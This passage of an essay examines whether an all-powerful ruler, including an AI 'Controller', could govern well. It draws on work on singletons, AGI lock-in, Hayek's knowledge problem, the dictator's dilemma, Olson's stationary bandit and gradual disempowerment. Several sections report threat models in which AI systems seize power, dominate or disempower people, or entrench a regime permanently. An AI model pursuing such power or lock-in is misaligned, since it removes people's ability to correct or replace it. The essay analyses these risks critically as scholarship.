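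### When the only government goes bad

States go bad too, but Bostrom lists several ways in which other states limit the damage. A country with a ruinous economic system falls behind its competitors, and other countries may invade it or intervene. Some of its people leave. Foreign inventions gradually reach those who stay, and the example of better-off societies encourages reform or revolution. None of this would happen in a bad singleton, because nobody would be outside it.

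Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, examined why the worst regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived. Allied armies destroyed Hitler's Reich within thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let people in China return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. In extracts from a draft of the chapter, published on the economics website Econlib (2005), Caplan concludes that a totalitarian regime lasts only if each leader's successor still believes in it. But a regime with free and prosperous rivals must either let its future leaders learn from them, which weakens their belief, or fall dangerously behind. A world government would not face this dilemma.

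Caplan's few examples all had rivals, so his history cannot show directly how a regime without any would behave. He openly guesses at the danger, giving a 5 percent chance, in a passage he reprinted on Econlib (2008), that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the career advice group 80,000 Hours, rates the danger lower. Such a regime would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate foreign competition, resistance at home and social change. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog, puts the chance of global tyranny within a century or two at far less than 50 percent, even if a world government already existed.

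But even a chance of tyranny far below 50 percent could be too high. In the earlier example, the two states score 2 each in an arms race and 3 each under an honest enforcer. If an enforcer that turned tyrant would leave each of them with minus 7, a 10 percent chance of tyranny would cancel the whole benefit, since nine-tenths of 3 less one-tenth of 7 is 2. If tyranny scored minus 97, a 1 percent chance would be enough. These numbers are invented, and if the arms race were likely to end in human extinction, its score would be far below 2 and a much riskier enforcer would be worth having. Caplan fears that exaggerated worries about doomsday will become the excuse for a world government that turns out to be the greater disaster.

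A benevolent singleton would lose the same sources of correction as a tyrannical one. If it were wrong about schools, no foreign country would have better schools to compare with its own. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it for this reason. That would help only if those societies were free to do things the singleton thought wrong, but the singleton could end the arrangement whenever it liked.

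### How AI could make a regime permanent

People often assume that no regime lasts forever. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, examines a common version of this view, which holds that the effects of anything we do now, except causing human extinction, will eventually "wash out". History seems to support this, since every past ruler has died and every institution has had to rely on new people, who changed it whether they meant to or not.

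Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that AGI could remove both causes of change. They think it would become technically possible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values perfectly, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Software would be better at this than people because each generation of officials understands the founders a little differently, whereas a computer can make exact copies of a program, store them in many places, compare them, and repair any that have changed. An AI official would also need no successor, so the problem Caplan thought decisive would never arise.

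Human rulers might be able to change themselves in a similar way. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people might learn to modify their own beliefs and preferences, so that a religious zealot could choose never to doubt again. If a ruler did this and stayed alive, their beliefs and preferences would be as fixed as a program's.

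A regime would not need all of this from the beginning. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, uses "lock-in escape velocity" to describe how a short period of entrenchment can grow into a longer one. For example, leaders of a world government who were secure for ten years could use that time to develop the technology to stay secure for fifty.

Finnveden and colleagues make a claim about what would be feasible, not about whether anyone would do it. Permanence also doesn't always favour tyrants. People who already had a good constitution could use the same methods to protect it, and might be glad to make slavery impossible forever, but they would have to be sure that what they made permanent was right.

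### How strong an AI system would have to be

Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, asks what would happen to people if AI systems that did not care about human flourishing gained a great deal of power. People might suffer domination, by which he means that the systems have illegitimate power over them. They might suffer incapacitation, losing the ability to get food and shelter or to build lives worth living. Or humanity might suffer disenfranchisement, losing its influence over the direction of civilisation.

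None of these follows from greater AI capability alone. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and influence, and everyone else gains too. Bales finds that the more radical losses depend on further assumptions, above all about how broad the systems' goals are. A system whose goal is to advise on one stock trade in the next minute has no use for most of the world's resources, while one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit of time or scale, might have a use for all of them.

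An AI system might also take control of people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales points out that this requires capabilities in a "Goldilocks zone". A system that is too weak cannot control people, and one that is strong enough gains nothing from their work and cannot be harmed by their anger. Even within the zone, trading with people might take fewer resources and be safer than fighting them. The zone doesn't matter, though, if the system's goal is to take the resources that people live on.

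Bales concludes that if AI systems become radically more capable than people and pursue power without limit, there is a fairly strong case that people will be radically disempowered. In 2024 he judged the arguments for those assumptions speculative. Progress in AI since then bears mainly on the capability assumption. It does not settle how broad the systems' goals will be or whether force will work better than trade.

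He assumes systems that are indifferent to people, so his argument does not apply directly to a benevolent Controller. But a system that sincerely pursued the good of everyone, everywhere and for all time, would have a reason to direct civilisation that a stock adviser lacks, because its goal is about as broad as a goal can be. Bales also describes a future in which people keep the Earth and live well there while AI systems run the rest of the galaxy. He calls these people largely disenfranchised, though he leaves it somewhat open whether they are disempowered. They are in much the same position as the people of the imagined country, who live comfortably but have no say in how they are ruled.

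Domination in the wider sense would require less, because it includes power that nobody uses. Bales thinks people would plausibly be subject to it once sufficiently capable AI systems controlled the army and the economy, whatever those systems then did.

### Treaties and a democratic world body

States sometimes solve coordination problems without a ruler. Suppose A and B, in the arms race above, choose every year instead of only once, and each threatens to build forever if the other ever builds. A state that cheats scores 4 instead of 3 in the first year, then 2 instead of 3 in every later year. If both states expect the rivalry to last more than one further year on average, neither gains by cheating. They need only a way to detect cheating promptly, which treaties with inspections can provide.

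Treaties have had real successes. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries phased out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and Bostrom gives treaties part of the credit for the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Yet the superpowers lived for decades with a danger they both recognised and disarmed only partly, although getting rid of most of their weapons could have saved them trillions of dollars. Negotiations take years, and one reluctant country can hold up the rest. Treaties also fail in theory in the case that worries Bostrom most, where a first strike destroys the other side, which then can't punish the attacker later.

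For such cases the world may need a body that can compel states, but its powers could be narrow. By Bostrom's account, the vulnerable world hypothesis supports only the ability to prevent a few catastrophes, such as wars between great powers and races to build weapons of mass destruction. It gives no reason to put the same body in charge of schools, wages or religion. A body that could inspect laboratories everywhere but had no control over taxation or territory would not be a singleton. It might become one if it kept its own nuclear weapons to deter cheats, an option Bostrom mentions. For surveillance, he suggests a system that works only when several independent parties give permission, a safeguard that would also suit the body's other powers.

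Voters could control a body like this, though perhaps not very well. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours small government, objects that voters already know too little about what their national governments do and would know even less about a world government. People harmed by its policies could not escape them by moving to another country. Both objections are reasonable grounds for giving the body few powers, but they apply at least as strongly to a Controller, whose subjects could neither leave nor vote it out.

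The best argument for a Controller over a democratic body is speed. Bostrom warns that disaster might follow the discovery of a black ball within days or even hours, and an assembly of two hundred nations could take too long to respond. But the assembly could decide in advance what an official or an AI system may do in an emergency, and for how long, much as Mill would have let a free people appoint a temporary dictator. The risk would then be that the assembly could not get its power back.

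## Whether one ruler can know enough

An authority that only prevents wars has to know a few things very well, such as where states keep their weapons and who is building new ones. A Controller that also runs the farms, schools and hospitals has to know far more, and Mill assumed only for the sake of argument that his despot knew all of it. There are three reasons to doubt that a single ruler could have this knowledge. Useful facts are scattered among millions of people, who often cannot put them into words. People hide what they think from those with power over them. Some of what a ruler would like to know does not exist yet, because people work out what they want by choosing and arguing.

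### Facts scattered among millions of people

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no single mind ever has all the relevant information about resources, techniques and people's wants. If one did, he accepted, finding the best economic plan would be a matter of logic. Experts may well have the best scientific knowledge, but an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or where a worker's skill would be more useful. A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half-empty. These facts change daily, and statistics that combine them leave out differences in location and quality that may matter for the decision. Hayek concluded that planners must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

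The man on the spot knows little about the rest of the economy, but he can learn much of what he needs from prices. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, the price of tin rises. Manufacturers then use less of it or switch to a substitute, and the price of the substitute rises too. Thousands of people save tin without being ordered to, and hardly any of them know why it is scarce.

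In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange had proposed that a socialist planning board could imitate this process. The board would start with any set of prices, raise a price whenever demand exceeded supply, and lower it whenever supply exceeded demand. In 1967 he thought a computer had made his task much simpler, since it could solve all the equations "in less than a second", though he allowed that some economies might be too complex for any computer. This answers an objection about calculation, but Hayek's essay is about where the numbers come from. A computer cannot assign cargo to a half-empty steamer that nobody has reported. Lange's older scheme copes better with this, because managers would use their own local knowledge and the board would only have to watch for shortages and surpluses. But that scheme keeps much of the market, and its prices would follow events more slowly because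 a board has to revise them.

The Soviet Union had able scientists and invested heavily in computing, but it failed in that field because of its institutions, according to an article from the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2025). Officials in Moscow directed all the research in Zelenograd, the Soviet counterpart to Silicon Valley, while Californian engineers moved between start-ups that were trying many things at once. The two countries also differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only weak evidence that central control caused the failure.

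### Whether AI reopens the planning debate

Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, suggests that AI has revived the debate over central planning because neither Ludwig von Mises, who began it, nor Hayek conclusively showed that such planning is impossible in principle. Hayek's argument relied on the difficulty of moving local knowledge to the centre. A machine that can record such knowledge and copy it anywhere reduces that difficulty.

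Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, work out when that would favour central control. They model a firm, such as a chain of cafés, with a headquarters and local managers. If a manager's knowledge cannot leave her head, the firm produces more when she owns her café's equipment, because she then gains more from learning what the neighbourhood likes. If AI can transfer her knowledge to headquarters, central ownership may be better. With *N* similar cafés, of which headquarters can keep track of *K*, it is certainly better when

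λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

λ is the number by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of that value she could produce on her own. Suppose there are a hundred cafés whose managers could each produce half the value alone. If headquarters can keep track of only ten, coordination has to multiply the value by about fifteen to meet the condition. If it can keep track of all hundred, multiplying the value by one and a half is enough. More processing power alone can therefore be enough to meet the condition.

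Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to Walmart, which linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987 and let central managers decide what each shop would stock. They also list cases that favour local decisions, including rare situations with little data, unusual tastes, and places too far away for quick instructions, such as Mars, where a signal from Earth can take more than 20 minutes to arrive. They expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

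Knowledge can also move from headquarters to local businesses. Goldfarb's reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, argues that much of a chain's know-how sits at headquarters, so AI could let a local restaurant owner do the forecasting and stock control that used to need a large company. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of the firm supports sweeping conclusions about command economies. That seems right, because Walmart's headquarters learns from customers who can shop elsewhere and suppliers who charge market prices, and a planner for a whole economy would have neither.

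Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, compared a computer planner with simulated markets in invented economies of 150 sectors. The planner averaged 0.10 on a scale where lower scores mean less harm, and the better of two kinds of market averaged 0.27. But only the planner used a table of what each industry needs from the others. About 41 percent of the sectors in a typical simulated economy had no firm at all, and the program fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero. Fernández Salguero says the result does not show that planning is better. The simulation gives almost no evidence about real economies.

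Some AI developers, such as Thinking Machines, side with Hayek. The company wrote that planning fails because people acquire productive knowledge through their work and hold it privately, not because planners lack intelligence. The economics blogger DBx (2026) took the passage from the *Wall Street Journal*.

Hayek's argument is against central planners, however, and a Controller need not be one. It could let farmers, shippers and café owners trade freely, and read the prices like everyone else. But prices reflect only what people can buy. They do not show whether people want a war or trust the courts, and they do not reflect the needs of people who cannot pay, so a starving family with no money does not raise the price of rice. On these matters a ruler depends much more on what people are willing to report.

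### What people hide from the powerful

Even supporters of planning accept that getting accurate information depends partly on people's motives. Cockshott and Cottrell, who believe that computers could plan an economy, wrote in 1993 that planners need "the right measures and incentives" as well as the right machines, so that people have an interest in reporting accurately. P2P Foundation's *Problem with Technosocialism* quotes this passage to criticize enthusiasts who consider only the machines.

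A ruler's power can give people a reason to hide their views from him. The Roman emperor Nero was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else. The Greek cities that held musical contests began sending him every available prize, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. The economist Ronald Wintrobe (1998) retells this story in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* to introduce what he calls the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to say anything that might displease him, so he knows less about what they think and has more reason to feel insecure.

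The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for people expressing preferences that differ from their private ones because of social pressure. *Now out of Never* (1991) uses the idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised even their participants. People who hid their dislike of their governments misled one another about how many others shared it, which made the governments look invincible. Once enough people lost their fear, opposition could grow very quickly. In late 1989, party officials assembled a crowd in Bucharest to hear the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu speak. He was visibly shocked when it jeered, and he was dead within four days.

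Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, give a formula for how fear makes praise less informative. Suppose a ruler opens clinics in a district and thinks there is a 50% chance that people there are happy with them. Happy people always praise the clinics. Unhappy people complain unless fear makes them praise the clinics too, which happens with probability *q*. If the ruler hears praise, the chance that the people are happy is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5*q*).

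| Chance that an unhappy district praises the clinics | Chance that a district that praises them is happy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 100% | 50% |

In the last row, the ruler knows no more after hearing the praise than before. Asking more people would not help, because they would all give the same answer.

Gehlbach and colleagues find that the dilemma disappears when a regime uses little repression, because praise is then mostly sincere. A very repressive ruler deals with it by sending out the security forces whether or not there is a threat. He stays in power, but he may never find out what is wrong with the clinics, and that ignorance harms his subjects more than him.

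Officials who depend on a ruler for their careers have reason to please him, even if he is benevolent and represses nobody. Egorov and Sonin (2024) observe that dictators end up, "almost as a rule", in an informational vacuum among loyal but incompetent subordinates. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a theoretical study of how autocracies decay, describes how repression can make this worse. Repression gives a dictator more to lose if he falls, so he chooses people for loyalty over competence, which leads to worse decisions.

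### Meat in Ryazan and grain in China

In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country would catch up with America in meat and milk production. Alexei Larionov, the party chief of the Ryazan region, promised to triple the region's meat deliveries to the state in 1959. To keep his promise, officials slaughtered dairy cows and breeding stock, took animals from private households, and bought meat in other regions to pass off as their own. Larionov declared success and received one of the country's highest honours. By the following year the region had too few animals left, deliveries collapsed, and Larionov killed himself. Khrushchev was far less frightening than Stalin, but officials still made false reports because he rewarded good news.

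In China the same kind of falsehood contributed to a famine. In 1958 Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to rapidly industrialise the country and reorganise farming. Local officials competed to report record harvests, and the state took its share of grain based on these reports, so a village whose officials had exaggerated could be left with almost nothing to eat. Most estimates of the deaths from 1959 to 1961 range from 15 to 45 million. The economist Amartya Sen notes in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that at the height of the famine the authorities believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did.

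Better data alone might not have saved the villages. In the summer of 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward in a private letter to Mao. His warning was fairly accurate, but Mao dismissed him and started a new drive against "rightists", which gave officials even more reason to keep quiet. In 1962 Mao told party officials, "Without democracy, you have no understanding of what is happening down below." By democracy he meant freer discussion under the party's leadership, not elections that could remove him.

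### Famines, elections and newspapers

Sen drew the bolder conclusion that no famine has ever taken place in a functioning democracy. He argued that a free press reports hunger while there is still time to act, and that with elections and opposition parties, a government that ignores the reports risks losing power. His main comparison is between India before and after independence. Between two and three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, many of them because they could not afford the food that was available. Since independence India has had serious crop failures but no famine on that scale, although it stayed very poor for decades.

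The political scientist Olivier Rubin disputed Sen's claim in *The Merits of Democracy in Famine Protection* (2009). He examined food crises under elected governments in Bihar in 1966, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, and concluded that famines do occur in electoral democracies and that party politics sometimes got in the way of relief. A defender of Sen can answer that these democracies functioned badly, or that too few people died for the crises to count as famines. Either answer narrows the claim, and the first could be given for any democracy that lets a famine happen, because the famine itself would look like evidence that the democracy functions badly.

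Sen also conceded that democracy does much less about hunger that falls short of famine. He and Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that the difference amounted to more deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had caused. China has had no comparable famine since 1962, even though it has not held competitive national elections. Democracy therefore seems to be neither necessary for preventing famine nor always sufficient. Sen's claim about knowledge is more modest and survives these objections. A government will find it hard to stay ignorant of mass starvation if journalists and opponents can publish what they see. A benevolent Controller could let them publish, but it could also ignore them without the risk of losing an election.

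### Preferences people have not formed yet

Even a ruler with every existing fact and only truthful reports might not know what people would choose, because they may not know themselves. The Adam Smith Institute's *Does AI make central planning work?* gives the example of someone who goes into a shop and buys something quite different from what they intended. Minton goes further in *The Hayekian knowledge problem is epistemic, not computational*. On his reading of Hayek, people create some economic knowledge only by exchanging things when they have something at stake, so even a superhuman AI could not collect it beforehand. Lange had made a similar point from the planner's side when he remarked that the television industry created the demand for television sets.

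An AI that could predict every choice would seem to solve this problem. Choices that have not been made yet might still be predictable, as tomorrow's weather often is. If the AI knew what people would want after trying something or arguing about it at length, it could give them that without the trial or the argument.

A ruler trying to predict what people would prefer may find more than one answer. For example, a town might be able to build either a tram network or wide roads. After ten years with trams, most residents would prefer trams, and after ten years with the roads, most would prefer driving. An AI ruler could predict both outcomes perfectly and still not know which to build, because its decision would create the preference it was trying to satisfy. The order in which people hear arguments can also affect what they prefer, since those who hear the shopkeepers first may reach a different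 view from those who hear the cyclists first. A town meeting has the same weakness, so if its decision deserves more weight than the AI's, that must be because the residents made it, which better forecasting would not change.

To predict what people would choose, a ruler also needs real choices to learn from. If it always acted on its forecasts, people would make fewer choices, and its records would increasingly describe how they used to behave. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which people who study a question for their own purposes also add to shared knowledge. In the model, AI that acts for them weakens their reason to study, and in the worst case shared knowledge gradually disappears. This result is theoretical, and an AI that did its own research could replace much of the lost science, but it would have more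 difficulty replacing people's discoveries about what suits them.

### Many heads against one good one

The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that many people together can find better answers than a few experts, even when every expert is cleverer than anyone in the larger group. She thinks that including more people usually brings in more ways of looking at a problem, and that they can combine these through discussion and then decide by majority vote.

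Landemore relies partly on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004, often summed up as "diversity trumps ability". Suppose the best possible plan for a city's water supply would score 100. The most skilled engineer improves a plan until it scores 80 and then gets stuck. A second engineer with the same training gets stuck at the same point. A plumber working alone would seldom get past 60, but happens to know how to raise this plan from 80 to 100. The engineer and the plumber together will do better than the two engineers.

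The theorem guarantees this only under strict conditions. It assumes that no single person always finds the best plan, that somebody can see an improvement whenever the group is stuck below the best plan, and that everyone agrees on which plan is better. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem is close to trivial once these assumptions are granted. Its group of experts amounts to many copies of the single best problem-solver, so it can do no better than one of them. Real experts differ from each other, and real voters often disagree about what counts as an improvement. The philosopher Jason Brennan adds that voters tend to share the same mistakes, and including more people does not correct an error that most of them make.

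These objections do not refute Landemore's observation that outsiders sometimes know what experts miss, but they show that the theorem does not prove democracies are wiser. The theorem also does not show that a superintelligence would need our help. A superintelligence that always found the best plan would fail the theorem's first condition. If it only usually found the best plan, people could help only where they saw something it had missed.

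### A ruler with good data and honest assistants

An AI Controller could avoid much of what misled kings and party leaders. It could use satellites to count Ryazan's cows and measure China's harvests, without relying on officials whose promotions depended on the numbers. It could interview every farmer, and respond within seconds to news that a steamer was half empty. It might be immune to flattery. If it replaced ambitious officials with honest AI assistants, bad news would reach it as quickly as good news. Judging such a ruler by the history of human autocrats would therefore overstate its ignorance.

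More data does not help much, though, if the people who produce it are afraid. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that the more a government represses its citizens, the less useful their behaviour is for training an AI system. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes how Yang tested this with 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and a censorship model from a Chinese company. Training the model on more censored posts hardly improved it, but adding Twitter posts by Chinese speakers, which were outside the censors' control, improved it considerably.

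Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that better AI will never solve a ruler's information problem, partly because dissidents are so rare. If a system is 99 percent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, it will wrongly flag about 10,000 others. They say no amount of computing power can change this, but a lower error rate would. With one error per million people, the system would wrongly flag about one person. Their other argument is stronger, which is that people learn which signals the authorities watch for and stop sending them, so the system is always trained on behaviour that has already changed.

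All this evidence comes from repressive states, and a Controller that had never punished anyone for complaining would hear more of the truth. But people would have to believe that it never would punish them, and they could neither reliably inspect its intentions nor remove it if they were wrong. Some would also mislead it for gain. A district that wants a new hospital has reason to exaggerate the old one's faults, whether a parliament or a Controller governs.

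Even honest assistants may share the Controller's mistakes and sincerely confirm them if they are copies of it or come from the same training, like the two engineers who get stuck on the same plan. Mill's members of Parliament could have given each other honest advice about strikes without finding out what the strikers knew. The Controller could build assistants that think differently from it, or consult people who do, but when they disagreed with it, it would still decide who was right, as Mao did when he read Peng's letter.

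## Why rulers serve the ruled, and how AI could change that

A ruler who knows that a district is hungry may still not feed it. The argument for the good despot therefore also needs the ruler to keep serving people year after year, and benevolence is only one possible motive for doing so. Many rulers who cared little for their subjects kept order and built roads because they gained from it. This self-interest could reinforce a ruler's benevolence or make up for its absence. But it may depend on people being useful to the ruler, and they could stop being useful if machines did most of the work.

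### The bandit who settles down

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson set out to answer a villager in southern Italy who had said that monarchy is the best government because the king owns the country and, like the owner of a house with bad wiring, fixes what is wrong. Olson thought there was some truth in this and found an example in China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory heavily and kept much of the money, but most people there apparently preferred him to the roving bandits he drove out.

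A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. His victims then have little reason to produce anything. A bandit who holds a territory and keeps other thieves out can get more by taking only part of what people produce, as a regular tax. People who know they can keep the rest will work and save, which gives him more to tax. He also gains from preventing murder, because it leaves him with fewer people to tax. Olson calls him a stationary bandit and says he has an "encompassing interest" in the territory because he gets a share of everything it produces.

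The ruler's share of the country's income determines which public services he will pay for. If he takes a third, he gets a third of any increase, so he will pay for a bridge only if it raises income by at least three times its cost. He won't build one that returns twice its cost, although the country would gain from it. Olson compares him to a rancher who waters and protects his cattle.

### How much the ruler takes

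Suppose people work less as taxes rise, so that a country's output is 100(1 − *t*), where *t* is the tax rate. A 50 percent tax then reduces output from 100 to 50. This leaves out the cost of public services to keep the arithmetic short.

An autocrat who lives on taxes receives 100*t*(1 − *t*), where *t* is the tax rate. This revenue is zero at a rate of 0, and also at 100 percent, when nobody works. The curve is symmetrical between these points, so it peaks at 50 percent. Output is then 50, of which the autocrat takes 25.

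Now suppose a majority rules, and its members earn a quarter of the country's income. They are as selfish as the autocrat and share all the tax among themselves, but they also keep a quarter of whatever income is left after tax. Together they receive

100*t*(1 − *t*) + ¼ × 100(1 − *t*)² = 25(1 − *t*)(1 + 3*t*).

This expression is zero when *t* is 1 or −⅓, so it peaks halfway between, at a tax rate of one third. At that rate, output is about 67.

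| Tax rate | Output | Autocrat receives | Majority receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| 33% | 67 | 22 | 33 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 31 |
| 67% | 33 | 22 | 25 |

The majority stops at a lower tax rate because its members also lose earnings when output falls. If they earned half the country's income, the same calculation would give a rate of zero. McGuire and Olson (1996) proved in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* that a majority that earns its income in the market always redistributes less to itself than an autocrat would, and that one that earns a large enough share redistributes nothing. Such a majority treats people who have no power as well as it treats itself. People without a vote can therefore do fairly well if their rulers earn a living from the same economy.

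How well rulers serve the ruled depends on how broad the rulers' interests are, and elections do not guarantee broad interests. Olson points out that a typical American lobby represents less than 1 percent of the country's earning capacity, so it has reason to keep asking for favours until they cost the country a hundred times what its members gain.

An autocrat might try to make up for high taxes by letting a province elect its own government. *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy* (Azfar and McGuire, 2001) uses the same model to show that this government would choose to do nothing. If the autocrat already takes half of all output, raising one more unit of tax costs residents about two units of income they would otherwise have kept. Spending that unit gives them back only about one, because the autocrat has already funded every service that returns more than twice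 its cost and takes half of the roughly two units of added output. A benevolent Controller could avoid this by taxing less, but a province that depends on the Controller's restraint has little power of its own.

### Rulers in a hurry

A stationary bandit behaves well only if he expects to stay. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and pays 5 a year in tax. A king who expects to rule for thirty years will collect 150 by leaving it alone, but a king who expects to fall within ten years gains more by seizing it. A ruler who expects no future in power has the same incentives as a roving bandit. Olson says this gives subjects reason to sincerely wish the king a long life, and to favour hereditary succession even though the king's son is rarely the best person for the job.

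People will not build a mill unless they also believe that the ruler will leave it alone. But an autocrat's promise is never fully credible, because no judge has the power to make him keep it. Olson found no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who consistently respected their subjects' property and contracts.

An AI Controller that never expected to lose power would have a longer time horizon than any king, and so more reason to look after whatever it taxed. Its permanence would also make its mistakes very dangerous. It would still have trouble making people believe its promises, for the same reason that kings did.

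Autocrats don't always follow their financial interests. *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that Olson treats the ruler much like a profit-maximising business, which doesn't describe Stalin or Mao. Olson could answer that dictators also want armies, prestige and more territory, all of which require revenue. But that doesn't explain why Stalin and Mao killed so many people who could have paid taxes. Olson admits that pure self-interest is a caricature of human motives, and his model is better for working out what a ruler has reason to do than for predicting what a fanatical one will do.

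### When people are not worth the cost

Olson notes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to conquer their neighbours or keep slaves, because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own food to make guarding him worthwhile. Stationary bandits appeared only after farming gave people a surplus worth taking. Capable machines could make the surplus people produce unimportant again.

Suppose a health programme costs the ruler 10 and raises the output of human labour by 30 percent, and the ruler takes half of any gain. If human labour produces 80, the programme adds 24, so the ruler gets 12 and funds the programme. If machines do almost everything and human labour produces only 5, the programme adds 1.5, so the ruler gets 0.75 and does not fund it. The programme would cure the same people of the same diseases in both cases, but a ruler who cares only about revenue stops funding it once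 human labour produces less than about 67.

This decision depends on how much people produce, not on their share of total output. If machines raised total output to 1,000 while people went on producing 80, labour's share would fall to 8 percent, but the ruler would still gain 12 from the programme. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) describes a similar difference between labour's share and workers' pay. Its estimates for twelve industrialised economies suggest that a technology that reduced labour's share would raise wages in all of them. A falling share alone therefore does not show that rulers will lose interest in their people.

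People's bargaining power depends more on the share of output they produce than on the amount. A general strike would stop almost all output in a country without machines, but only 8 percent in the country where people produce 80 of the 1,000 units. The second country's ruler still has a reason to keep people healthy but much less reason to give in to their demands.

### Soldiers, officials and taxpayers

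Rulers need people's work and obedience as well as their taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies have served people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. But it suggests that people's work may have mattered even more. States needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian police force is made up of people who can refuse orders, and a government that harms their families too much risks losing their loyalty.

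AI could replace taxpayers, officials and soldiers without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human managers may lose customers to one that lets AI systems decide faster. A government that insists on human officers may fear falling behind a rival that replaces them with AI. Each has a good reason to hand over a little more control, even though the people in all of them end up with less influence.

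Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment from a more extreme outcome, absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be rich, crime may be low and public services may work well. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems to write laws that voters cannot follow, and protests have little effect on a state that no longer needs anyone's cooperation. This is close to the imagined country of contented people with no say, except that its people may still think they have a say. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

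Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would solve the economic problem but make the political one worse. A government funded by people's taxes depends on their work and cooperation. If people live on government payments instead, the government has economic power over them. They might still be able to vote it out, but they would have less leverage if it ignored the result.

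*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The scenarios also describe a situation that has never existed, since every state so far has needed a great deal of human labour. The closest real cases are countries that depend on oil revenue.

### What oil states suggest

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because those people bring them profit or can threaten their hold on power. Governments funded by oil need their people's work less, and many have neglected their people, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect. Rulers who rely on oil still need people to pump and guard it, and they have some reason to develop other industries because oil runs out.

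Oil states have a mixed record. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each of them since the 1970s. In Oman, Sultan Qaboos expanded public services, and child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births between 1971 and 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where President Obiang's small circle kept the wealth, child deaths fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI before governments lose their reason to care about citizens, lists Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is very hard to believe given the fall in child deaths.

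Eibl and Hertog attribute the generosity of most Gulf monarchies, and of Oman's especially, to credible threats of revolt. If they are right, the sultan needed his people's consent even though he did not need their taxes, so a defender of the good despot cannot cite Oman as proof that a ruler can serve people he does not need. Drago and Laine doubt that threats of revolt would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones.

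Norway shared its oil wealth widely, through a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per person. It had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before anyone found the oil. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Timing matters for AI as well, because voters can insist on owning part of the new wealth while they still have bargaining power, but may find it much harder to get a share once their government no longer needs them.

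### How a few people could end up in charge

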